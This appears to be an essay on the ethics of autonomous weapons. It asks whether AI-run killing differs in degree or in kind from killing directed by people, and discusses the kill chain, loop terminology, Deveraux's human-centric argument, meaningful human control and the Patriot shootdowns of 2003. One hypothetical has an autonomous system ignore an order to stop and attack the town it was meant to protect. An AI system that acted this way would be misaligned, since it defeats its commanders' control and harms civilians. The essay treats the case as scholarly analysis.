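# Human-Directed and AI-Run Killing in War: A Difference of Degree or of Kind?

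## The phases of a strike and what "degree" and "kind" mean

Before an armed force attacks something, it has to notice it and work out what it is. For most of history, people did this with their own eyes and ears. Every modern military now leaves part of this work to machines, and some weapons that carry AI (software for tasks that used to take human intelligence, such as recognizing a vehicle in an image) can do all of it. In February 2025 Russia deployed a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

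Philosophers, lawyers and military officers disagree about how handing tasks in a strike to a machine changes the act of killing. Some hold that it only reduces human involvement, as bombers and guided missiles did. Others hold that killing on a machine's decision is a different kind of act, open to an objection that applies to no killing by a soldier. The answer depends largely on which tasks the machine takes over.

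### The kill chain

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as the process of selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a response to each. A "target" here is anything an armed force considers attacking or otherwise acting on, so a truck can be a target before anyone decides to fire at it. Planners schedule attacks on targets that appear early enough. For those that appear too late, the U.S. military uses six steps in sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Soldiers call this the kill chain, although *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference text from The Lightning Press, applies the same steps to nonlethal actions such as airdrops.

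The phrase dates from 1996, when Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that by about 2025 the military would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on Earth. It became an unofficial slogan and later expanded to include "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

Finding means picking up a sign of something that may be a target, and fixing means establishing what and where it is. Tracking means keeping it under observation so that nobody loses it or confuses it with a similar object nearby. In the target step, staff choose a weapon, check the strike against the law and the rules of engagement, and get approval. Engaging is the attack, and assessing means finding out what the attack did.

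All six steps come late in a longer process. The US manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), places the steps from find to engage in its fifth phase, mission planning and force execution. In NATO's version of the cycle, as Bode and Huelss describe it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), commanders have by then set objectives, staff have developed a list of targets and compared the means of attacking them, and a commander has assigned forces. People have therefore made many decisions before any particular launcher or tank appears on a screen.

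The moral argument needs only three phases: detection, identification and engagement. Detection is the find step. Identification covers fix and track, since tracking maintains the identification until the moment of attack. Engagement covers target and engage, so it includes both the decision to attack this object now and the release of the weapon. Assessment is left out because it comes after the killing and mostly affects the next one.

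In detection, a human analyst watches video, listens to intercepted radio traffic, reads reports from patrols, and picks out what deserves a second look. When a machine takes over this phase, software flags patterns in sensor data. It can also search data other than images. Bode and Huelss cite an American test of a program nicknamed Skynet that searched mobile phone records in Pakistan for possible targets of drone strikes.

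Identification requires more of a person because a camera often cannot record what matters about an object. Air Force doctrine separates a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and how much that matters to the enemy. Analysts can seldom observe functional characteristics directly, so they infer them, with some speculation. A machine usually identifies an object by comparing sensor data with a target profile, such as a radar signature or the shape of a vehicle. If the software has learned its categories from examples, its output is a probability. People already act on identifications they cannot check by eye. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot engaging an aircraft beyond visual range. A computer has identified the aircraft, mostly from radar, and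 the pilot has no image of it. The pilot weighs the computer's report against the aircraft's height, speed and identification signals, then decides whether to fire.

When a person runs the engagement phase, they judge whether attacking this object now is worth it, given who else is nearby, and give the order. A machine that runs the whole phase releases its weapon when its sensor readings meet conditions that someone set earlier. Machines also time the shot, steer the munition and set off the warhead in engagements where a person makes the decision to attack. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) treats an engagement as a series of these functions, and notes that the US military eventually deployed weapons that performed all of them autonomously.

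### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

The Pentagon calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This definition comes from a directive updated in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the definition expressly includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. States have not agreed on a common definition, but the words "select and engage" have some influence in their talks about new law.

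These definitions do not depend on how intelligent the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people mean by "autonomy": the machine's relationship to its human controller, its complexity, and the task it performs. A landmine and a toaster are both simple devices that run without supervision once someone has set them, and they differ morally only because of the task each performs. Calling a phase of a strike "AI-run" therefore means that software performs the task a person would otherwise perform.

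A decision-support system is software that finds, sorts or recommends targets and leaves the order to attack to a person. It can run detection and identification without being connected to a weapon. In June 2026 a Pentagon official described the department's AI in these terms, saying that its tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

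A second set of terms describes a person's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A person is in the loop if the weapon engages only what that person has decided to attack. A person on the loop does not choose the individual targets but can watch the weapon at work and stop it. A person out of the loop can neither watch nor stop the weapon once it is active. In Just Security's comparison with the Pentagon's terms, "in the loop" roughly matches "semi-autonomous," and "on the loop" is closest to "operator-supervised."

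Writers apply these terms differently. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classes a self-aiming rifle as on the loop because the rifle picks the moment to fire, even though a human must first select the target. By Scharre and Horowitz's test, the rifle's user is in the loop. Their test is better here because it depends on who chooses the target. The entry also considers a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a set area. Its commander can switch it off, but no human can monitor and react at the gun's speed, so it is doubtful that the commander is on the loop. *Warfare* concludes that on and out of the loop generally differ in degree rather than kind. That conclusion is about how to classify machines and doesn't settle whether the moral reasons differ.

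One weapon can also occupy more than one loop position, because the position depends as much on how a force uses the weapon as on its engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

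The loop usually covers only the last part of a strike, when a weapon selects and attacks a target. Bode and Huelss point out that this leaves out the earlier planning. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, would expand the loop to include design and tasking, so that a human is always inside it.

### Degree, kind and threshold

Two acts differ in degree when the same moral reasons apply to both, but more strongly to one than to the other. A moral reason is any consideration that counts for or against doing something. For example, driving through a village at 50 kilometers an hour differs in degree from driving through it at 120, because the danger to people on the street counts against both, but much more heavily against the second.

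Two acts differ in kind when a moral reason applies to one and not at all to the other. Suppose two people fail to help a neighbor move house, and one of them had promised to come. Both leave the neighbor with the same boxes to carry, but the broken promise counts against only one of them.

As defined here, a difference of kind need not be bigger or more important than a difference of degree, although in everyday speech the phrase tends to mean a very big difference. The same objection applies to a strike that kills one bystander and a strike that kills 500, so they differ only in degree, yet the gap is enormous. Breaking a promise to return a pencil is different in kind from simply keeping a pencil, because it brings in a reason that was absent before, but it hardly matters. A difference of kind can also favor the machine. If killing out of hatred is worse than killing without it, then hatred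 is a reason that can count against a gunner's act but never against the output of a targeting program that has no feelings.

A difference can also begin as one of degree and become one of kind, because facts can change gradually until a new reason applies. A patient who signs a consent form after a small dose of sedative still understands what she signs, so she has consented to the operation. If the dose rises a milligram at a time, her understanding fades with no sudden drop until she would sign anything. A surgeon who operates on her then does so without her consent, an objection that did not exist at the low dose. Nobody can name the milligram at which her consent stopped being valid, but acts well to either side of a blurred threshold still differ in kind.

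Gradual change in the technology therefore does not settle the moral question. Someone can accept that each new weapon removes only a little more human involvement than the last and still believe that the two ends of the series differ in kind, but they must then name a reason that applies at only one end. Someone who denies any difference of kind must show that each proposed reason also applies to killing by humans or is not a reason at all.

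### One strike, told five times

In a hypothetical strike, the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher parked under trees beside a road that civilians use. Its crew of three has fired on a town and is preparing to fire again. In every version of the example, the same munition destroys the launcher and kills the crew without harming anyone on the road. The versions differ only in how the work is divided between humans and AI. Keeping the outcome fixed prevents a difference in the number of dead from being mistaken for a difference in the act.

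| Version | Detects the truck | Identifies it | Decides to attack it | Sets area, time and type of target | Human position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | People | People | People | In the loop |
| 2 | AI | People | People | People | In the loop |
| 3 | AI | AI | A person approves | People | In the loop |
| 4 | AI | AI | AI | A person | On or out of the loop |
| 5 | AI | AI | AI | AI | On or out of the loop |

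The phases are a better guide than the loop vocabulary, which has a single label for the first three versions and does not distinguish the fourth from the fifth.

In version 1, an analyst looking through drone video notices the truck. She studies the shape under the netting with a colleague, compares its position with reports of where the rockets came from, and concludes that it is a launcher. An officer considers the road and orders the strike. Even here machines play a part, since the bomb steers itself to the target a person has chosen.

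In version 2, software scans the video from every drone in the sector and marks the truck. The analyst starts from the marker, and the rest happens as before. A person no longer decides where to look or what merits attention.

Version 3 adds a label. The software labels the object a rocket launcher, attaches a confidence score and recommends a strike, and the officer approves or refuses. She may still examine the video and reach her own view, but the strike no longer requires a person to decide what the object is.

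In version 4 the officer never sees the truck. Before launch she enters the boundaries of an area, a period of two hours and a target profile for rocket launchers, and the weapon searches until something matches. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern looking for enemy radars in the same way, and its operator does not know which radar it will hit. By Deveraux's account, American policy requires a weapon that cannot finish its task within its limits to get new instructions from a human, and to return to base or destroy itself if it cannot reach one. No human decides to attack this particular launcher at this moment, given the traffic around it. If the officer can watch the weapon and call it off, she is on the loop and has a veto, but she still does not make that decision.

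The border between versions 3 and 4 is unclear in places. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a specific formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human chose the formation, but the Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether that choice still applies to a lone tank that the swarm hunts down and that may not have belonged to the formation.

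In version 5, a commander gives the system the aim of stopping the rocket fire on the town and switches it on. The system, rather than a human, now decides what kind of target to attack, where and when. It works out, for example, that destroying launchers will serve the aim better than cutting the road that supplies them. No source describes a military that fights like this today. The nearest thing is what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare," in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions while offering commanders courses of action to choose from. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

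American targeting doctrine is moving along this series. NDTV reports that an unpublished revision, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." This wording does not show how far the doctrine is moving, because an "action" could be a search, as in version 2, or an attack, as in version 4.

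## The human-centric argument for a difference of degree

Even in version 5, people built the system, gave it an aim and switched it on. Deveraux, a US Army major and strategist at the Army War College, bases his argument on facts like these. He thinks the debate about autonomous weapons focuses on what an operator can do after activating one, and so overlooks most of the human work behind a strike. He argues that a human is always in the loop, and that "the human's involvement varies depending on where one begins tracking the process."

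He wrote his monograph, which the college published in January 2026, to change American policy on the use of these weapons. He doesn't ask whether AI-run killing differs from human-directed killing in degree or in kind, so the argument below is partly a reconstruction. Steps 1 to 4 stay close to his text. Step 5 is an assumption he needs to reach a conclusion about morality.

1. People design every weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it.
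2. Doing these things amounts to controlling the weapon, because it acts only within the parameters and restrictions that people have set.
3. People therefore control every weapon, including one that picks its own target after activation.
4. Weapons differ in how much people do after activation, so a human seems to be missing only if an observer starts tracking the process late.
5. The moral reasons for and against a killing apply to the human decisions behind it, and they are the same reasons whether people decide early or late.
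6. Human-directed and AI-run killing therefore differ only in degree.

Deveraux treats autonomous weapons much as he treats artillery, which is some evidence that he would accept step 5. He writes that, with either weapon, a force planning a strike near civilians needs to be very certain of its target, while troops whose position is about to fall can act on less certainty. He also cites a 2018 American working paper that compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fired at the same area. The only inherent difference he mentions concerns drones that fight other drones, because losing a machine isn't the same as losing a life. That difference depends on what the weapon destroys, and it would remain even if a person chose every target.

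### The four pillars and Work's principle

Deveraux would still set conditions on the use of autonomous weapons. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and he complains that the Pentagon's directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without specifying what commanders must do. He proposes four requirements, which he calls pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. If a unit meets them, he would consider its judgment before launch sufficient.

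Certification applies to the people who plan for or operate the weapon. Deveraux wants one organization, perhaps the Army's Fires Center of Excellence, to be responsible for the doctrine and training. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and graded, simulated missions. He doesn't think experience with other weapons can replace this, since even dropping a bomb and firing a mortar require different skills.

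Authority concerns who may order a launch and what they must do first. Deveraux would accept that a trained and certified staff exercises enough judgment for a launch by following an ordinary planning process for a legal attack. He warns against reserving the decision for the secretary of war or a theater commander, because units would then seldom use the weapon. A division might control weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion could control less controversial ones.

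Restrictions limit how a unit uses the weapon. The department could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Staffs would also work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Deveraux would rather forbid certain actions than permit only a few targets, because he wants commanders to have room to assess each mission.

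Accountability covers what happens after a mistake, and Deveraux thinks mistakes are inevitable. The unit investigates and passes on what it learns to designers, trainers and other users, possibly through a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents. An investigation does not have to end with anyone losing their job.

Under the pillars, the officer in version 4 would exercise nearly all of her judgment before launch. She would have a qualified staff and written authority to use the weapon. Her restrictions would be the boundaries of the area, the two-hour limit and the target profile. If the weapon hit a bus, investigators would ask how she had planned the mission.

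The authority pillar takes its standard from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who proposed seven rules in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Under one rule, people have exercised appropriate judgment if the weapon selects a target as part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack." The weapon may then finish the sequence alone. Work gives the example of a dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles. Each munition picks out a vehicle and attacks it within seconds, so requiring a person to approve every attack would take 40 operators per dispenser. He fears that commanders under such a requirement would turn to unguided weapons, which can do more harm to bystanders.

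Work's principle demands more than it first seems to, because it covers only a decision to carry out a lawful attack. Under another of his rules, nobody can validly determine whether an attack on a specific target is lawful without enough information about the weapon, the target, the surroundings and any civilians present. The officer can have that information in version 3, but in version 4 she doesn't know which launcher the weapon will find or who will be on the road beside it. Work allows people to activate weapons that choose their own targets, so he must think that knowing the area and the type of target can be enough, but his principle doesn't specify when it is.

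### Where the loop begins

Deveraux draws part of his case against the loop from Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who was his service's first chief responsible AI ethics officer. In an article in the magazine Providence, Chapa describes how an American pilot fires an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set region of the sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire at that aircraft, but not if it includes only the choice of the missile's course.

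Chapa's example shows that the label is unreliable, because the same missile and the same pilot fit both descriptions. But however anyone draws the loop, the pilot has determined that this aircraft is hostile and has decided to attack it. In version 4, nobody has made that decision about this launcher, and a larger loop only includes other decisions that people made earlier.

Chapa also objects that people who use loop vocabulary start with the machine's task and then look for a place to put the human. He would first define what people must do in war, and then ask where a machine can help. Either side could accept this, since someone might well count choosing each target among the human tasks. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, likewise wants the Pentagon to stop evaluating AI by a human's position in a loop, and to ask instead how, and how far, people keep control. This is part of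 DiNapoli's case for meaningful human control, a contested standard for how far people must understand, direct and limit the use of force. Giving up the idea of the loop therefore doesn't commit anyone to Deveraux's conclusion.

In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) questions the division between autonomous weapons and all others. He argues that autonomy "is a matter of degree and is relational," meaning that a thing is autonomous to some extent and with respect to something else. The AMRAAM, for example, is independent of the pilot in how it reaches its target but depends on the pilot to choose that target. Müller infers that supporters of a ban will struggle to say which weapons it covers. That is a difficulty for anyone drafting a treaty, but it doesn't establish the degree view, because a blurred boundary can still separate acts that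 differ in kind, as it does with the sedated patient.

Müller's argument about timing is better. The law of war requires that harm to civilians be proportionate to the military aim, and he thinks a commander can make this judgment in advance by choosing where the weapon operates. A commander who sends an armed drone over a stretch of ocean, with good reason to believe that only the enemy's navy is there, has already taken civilians into account. The officer in version 4 has no such assurance, since a bus could pass the launcher at any moment. She can estimate the usual traffic but can't know who will be there when the weapon strikes.

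Nathan Reitinger's encyclopedia entry, *Warfare*, puts supervised and unsupervised weapons on a single scale, because machines such as the sentry gun often act too fast for an operator to stop them. Someone with two seconds to intervene is in almost the same position as someone with no off switch. Deveraux agrees that supervisors of defensive systems may be less involved than people suppose, citing both the machines' speed and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Both writers give good reason to doubt that moving from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" crosses a moral boundary. But their reason is that a supervisor may contribute little, which is a problem for the view that every weapon is under human control.

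### Causing a death and judging it

Saying that people are "in control" of a strike can mean that they cause it and set bounds on it. It can also mean that they judge it, which requires that someone consider whether this killing is justified, know enough to answer, and be able to answer no. Steps 1 to 4 support only the first claim. The conclusion about morality also requires the second, because the reasons for and against a killing can guide it only if somebody weighs them.

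Suppose an employer sets her hiring software to reject every applicant who has been out of work for more than a year. She causes each rejection and sets its limits, but she has never considered the applicant who spent that time in a hospital. She could reply that she thought about the rule and that it covers him. This is a real form of judgment, and the officer in version 4 exercises it when she decides that the weapon may attack any rocket launcher it finds in the area within two hours. But she has judged a type of case, and her judgment is only as good as her reasons for thinking there will be no exceptions.

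Even people who are firmly in the loop can cause a strike without judging it. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) observe that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, isn't human control in any substantive sense. The officer in version 3 could be doing that. An officer who carefully studies a stretch of ocean before launching a version 4 weapon may exercise more judgment than one who approves 50 recommendations an hour. Leaving more phases to people therefore doesn't guarantee more judgment, which counts against Deveraux's opponents as well.

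*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) also gives reason to doubt that involvement is a single quantity. It treats the control that people build into a weapon before an engagement and the "finger on the button" they may have during one as two separate dimensions. A force can have a great deal of built-in control without having any during the engagement. An account that starts earlier in the process includes the design work, but that doesn't make the design work a decision about a particular attack.

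### Deputies and tools

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh reaches a similar conclusion to Deveraux without claiming that humans stay in control. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that sending a robot into battle is ethically not much different from sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case we deputize an agent "we do not then directly control." Armies do this all the time. In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) points out that a commander leaves subordinates to apply their own detailed criteria for when to kill, and so can't say in advance who will die, how or when.

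MacIntosh also denies that the last moment is always the best time to decide. A commander may think more clearly while planning than in the confusion of battle, in which case reconsidering could lead to a mistake. MacIntosh argues that if the commander's best guess at launch is that nobody should reconsider, a weapon that strikes seconds later differs only in degree from one that strikes years later. This is a better defense of step 5 than anything in Deveraux's monograph, because it gives a reason to think an early judgment might be as good as a late one. But MacIntosh accepts that there are grounds to reconsider if the commander learns that many more people will die than expected, and the longer a weapon waits, the more time there is for the facts to change.

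The comparison with soldiers leaves out that a commander who deputizes a soldier passes the judgment to another person, who can see that the man in front of him is surrendering and hold fire. If the commander deputizes a machine instead, no one judges the individual killing unless the machine can. MacIntosh makes an exception for the limits of robot technology at a given time, and he imagines a program so sophisticated that it is in effect a moral agent. For such a machine, he would replace the demand for human control with a demand for "meaningful moral control," because he thinks a good robot that kills only people who deserve it is better than a bad human who kills people who don't.

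Reitinger says that no such machine exists. In *Warfare* he describes today's weapons as tools, even though an operator's order may now consist of switching on a device that selects its own targets. The human-centric view can't treat the same weapon as both a tool and a deputy. If the weapon is a tool, people must supply all the judgment in the strike, and in version 4 they must do so before launch. A deputy could supply some of that judgment, but the killing would then rest partly on a decision that no human made. Deveraux's claim that humans are always in control requires the weapon to be a tool, so he can't use MacIntosh's account of deputies to explain how a weapon would handle whatever the planners failed to consider.

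### Is human control true by definition?

Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define the loop more broadly, to include everything people consider when they design and use these weapons. He says no weapon could then fall outside human control, but changing the definition wouldn't make any weapon easier to control.

Suppose the system in version 5 ignores an order to stop and attacks the town it was supposed to protect. People designed it, tasked it and chose where to switch it on, so by Deveraux's definition it is under human control throughout. But the townspeople would say that people had lost control of it. Under the Pentagon's directive, designers must guard against a loss of control, and Deveraux himself wants units to report weapons that behave irregularly. He therefore needs a definition of "control" that allows people to lose control of a weapon. Under such a definition, step 3 is a factual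 claim that could be false of some weapons.

The definition also doesn't help us compare two strikes. If a human controls every possible weapon, then a human controls the weapon in both version 1 and version 5, but that gives no reason to think the two are morally alike. Similarly, every death has a cause, but this doesn't show that a murder and a heart attack differ only in degree.

Deveraux could reply that investigators use the wide loop to decide where to look for human judgment, and the four pillars to test whether it was adequate. A commander who launches a weapon with an untrained staff, or without authority, fails the test despite being in the loop. Investigators could therefore find that judgment was bad or absent, so the framework isn't empty. I see no fault in this as a defense of the pillars, but it gives up the argument from steps 1 to 3. The test is now whether people judged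 well enough, and the fact that they designed and tasked the weapon doesn't settle that.

The pillars can also fail to stop bad judgment. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target, watch a road that the enemy must use for supplies. Operators might set them to attack when three or more vehicles appear or when they identify a fuel truck. A certified staff could plan this mission, an authorized commander could order it, and the order could state the hours and the area. Three trucks carrying families away from the fighting would still meet the first condition. A ban on attacking civilian-looking wheeled vehicles would protect them, but Deveraux offers that ban only as an option, and it would also protect many of the supply trucks he wants to hit. He adds that strikes could happen without any human being aware of them, and he proposes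 surveillance afterward to find out. No one could investigate a strike until it was discovered.

### Control without a button for each shot

An alternative to Deveraux's view need not require a person to press a button for each shot. Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, rejects that requirement. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written after a 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons, she says that by control she means processes and rules, and that the term never meant physical control. Nobody has physical control of an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. She also thinks it is wrong-headed to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon just because a human fired the mortar.

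Roff's account, developed with Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36, has three levels of human control. Before a war, people exercise control through design, purchasing and training. During the war they control attacks, and afterward they hold one another accountable. This resembles Deveraux's framework. Roff argues that meaningful human control and the American standard of appropriate human judgment are essentially the same, but Deveraux considers the American standard more permissive.

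On Roff's account, unlike Deveraux's, control can be absent. If a weapon does not comply with the rules, using it is impermissible, no matter how many people designed and tasked it. Roff and Moyes are mainly concerned with the use of the weapon, at the level of attacks. They ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and for a user who understands the intended outcome, the weapon and the setting. They also require that someone be able to act in time, that someone be accountable, and that a person start the weapon while the information about its surroundings "is still relevant."

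Most of these requirements come in degrees. A weapon can be more or less predictable, and the officer's information about the road can be ten minutes old or two hours old. To that extent Roff and Moyes support the human-centric view, because handing over one more task may weaken control only a little. But information can become so old or incomplete that nobody has judged the attack, and then a new objection applies. Roff and Moyes don't say where that happens, and they expect the choice of threshold to be political. Roff thinks the underlying dispute is about which decisions a commander may delegate, and that objections about technical limits and human dignity are often versions of that dispute.

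## The argument from mines, homing missiles and ship defences

Commanders have delegated some of these decisions to machines since the Second World War. The Fido, an American torpedo that located German submarines with underwater microphones, entered combat in May 1943. Work's history for CNAS covers eight decades of such weapons. Deveraux adds other examples and thinks these weapons establish a precedent for "outsourcing an aspect of lethality to machines without direct human supervision."

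The parity argument draws a moral conclusion from this precedent. Armed forces have long let machines complete phases of the kill chain, and most people accepted it. Newer weapons extend the same practice, so anyone who accepts the old weapons has no grounds for calling AI-run killing a new kind of act. This argument goes further than Deveraux, who uses the old weapons mainly to draw attention to the planning people do before an attack.

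### What the machines did and what people fixed

| Weapon | Phases the machine ran | What people fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR sea mine | Detection, identification, engagement | Where the mine lay and which sounds would trigger it |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | A second detection, then identification and engagement | Which ship to fire at, its direction and its estimated distance |
| Sense and Destroy Armor round | Part of engagement: picking out and hitting single vehicles | Which group of vehicles to attack and where to aim |
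| Harpy | Detection, identification, engagement | The search area and the class of radar |
| Phalanx, in automatic mode | Detection, identification, engagement, and assessment | When to switch to automatic mode |
| Aegis, in automatic mode | Detection, identification, engagement | The conditions for firing |
| Patriot, in automatic mode | Detection, identification, engagement | The battery's position and the criteria for a hostile track |

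The CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo," is the best precedent for the parity argument. The US Navy fielded it in 1979 to keep Soviet submarines out of the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. It was anchored in deep water, and when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo that homed in on the vessel. Surface ships did not trigger it. The risk of hitting anything else was extremely low, according to Work, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

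The Navy fielded the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the early 1980s. A crew would fire it toward an enemy ship that people had already detected beyond the horizon. The ship could move during the flight, so if the missile arrived and found nothing, it would search the whole area the ship could have reached at top speed with its radar. The crew would have a particular ship in mind, but the missile might find another one first. The Navy never used the missile in combat and retired it in the 1990s.

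The Sense and Destroy Armor round left much less for the machine to decide. Each artillery shell released two small munitions on parachutes, which scanned a circle about 150 meters across and fired down at any armored vehicle they sensed. The US Army used its limited stock in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and destroyed nearly 50 vehicles, according to Deveraux. The gunners had already decided which group of vehicles to attack, so the munitions only selected individual vehicles within it.

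Saxon notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016) that the last human decision with the Harpy is to launch it. The manufacturer told Saxon that there is "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, but its promotional material describes the Harpy as detecting, attacking and destroying radars autonomously.

The other three weapons defend ships, troops or bases against aircraft and missiles. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that, according to the US Navy, can search for, evaluate, track and engage a threat by itself, then assess whether the threat has been destroyed. An operator normally chooses what such a gun fires at, and turns on the automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats to handle. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, has several modes that give the machine more or less authority to fire. The Patriot, a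 land-based missile battery, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it won't fire until an operator authorizes the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

In automatic mode, these defenses resemble version 4 with the officer on the loop, while the CAPTOR and the Harpy resemble it with nobody on the loop. None of the seven resembles version 5, because people always decided what kind of thing to attack.

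### How much acceptance proves

Deveraux's list of precedents also includes landmines, among the oldest weapons that act without an operator. Armies laid them for generations, but most states have since joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine can't distinguish a soldier's step from a child's. Long use therefore doesn't show that a weapon was permissible. A ban doesn't prove that a weapon is wrong either, because if it did, laying a mine would become more or less wrong each time a state joined or left the treaty.

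People also accepted these weapons under particular conditions. Work writes that the US military pursued autonomous weapons "only for rigidly prescribed situations." The CAPTOR operated where there were no civilians, and the Phalanx deals with threats that leave people only seconds to react. Defenses like the Phalanx also aim at missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than at people on the ground, and their operators are close enough to disable them by hand. Version 4 meets none of these conditions. Its weapon searches for targets for up to two hours beside a road that civilians use, and the officer may have no way to stop it.

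There is even less of a record for offensive weapons that search for their own targets. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found only one loitering munition in operation anywhere, the Harpy. The US had developed others but decided against them.

One of these, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, was almost exactly the weapon in version 4. The US Air Force and Army developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then moved away. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles, and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or flew for longer. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have added costs and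 new vulnerabilities. Deveraux says that high costs and simple target-recognition software held back this class of weapons, and he thinks cheap drones and AI have since changed that.

The officials who accepted the CAPTOR refused a weapon that would hunt launchers on land, so the parity argument lacks a precedent where it most needs one. But they refused it because the risk would grow with the size of the area and the length of the flight. That is a difference of degree, which gives little support to the view that AI-run killing differs in kind. Work doesn't report that anyone at the Pentagon thought it wrong in itself for a machine to choose which launcher to destroy.

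A military can also come to accept a weapon without anyone having thought hard about it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this happened with the system's automatic mode. Engineers took the logic for this mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, partly because it was available. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 war, crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which came too fast for people to manage each engagement. The Army was so pleased with the results that it began to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in 1992, but he says his warning had no effect.

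### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Three crew members died, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot system mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment also failed to answer the battery's signal, most likely because it had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early and trust the system. They fired, killing the pilot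 and navigator. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

After that, commanders kept their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley recounts that this precaution failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready." He meant only to prepare for an attack, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead.

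The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that Hawley called unacceptable in an earlier Army report. In the other engagements, batteries fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board called the missile defense a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

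The shootdowns show that a practice can be widely accepted and still be badly run. They don't show that automatic killing is a different kind of act, because people make the same mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Work attributes the mistake to overload among the ship's commanders, and thinks better automation might have prevented it. The objection in all three cases is that someone attacked an aircraft after a preventable misidentification.

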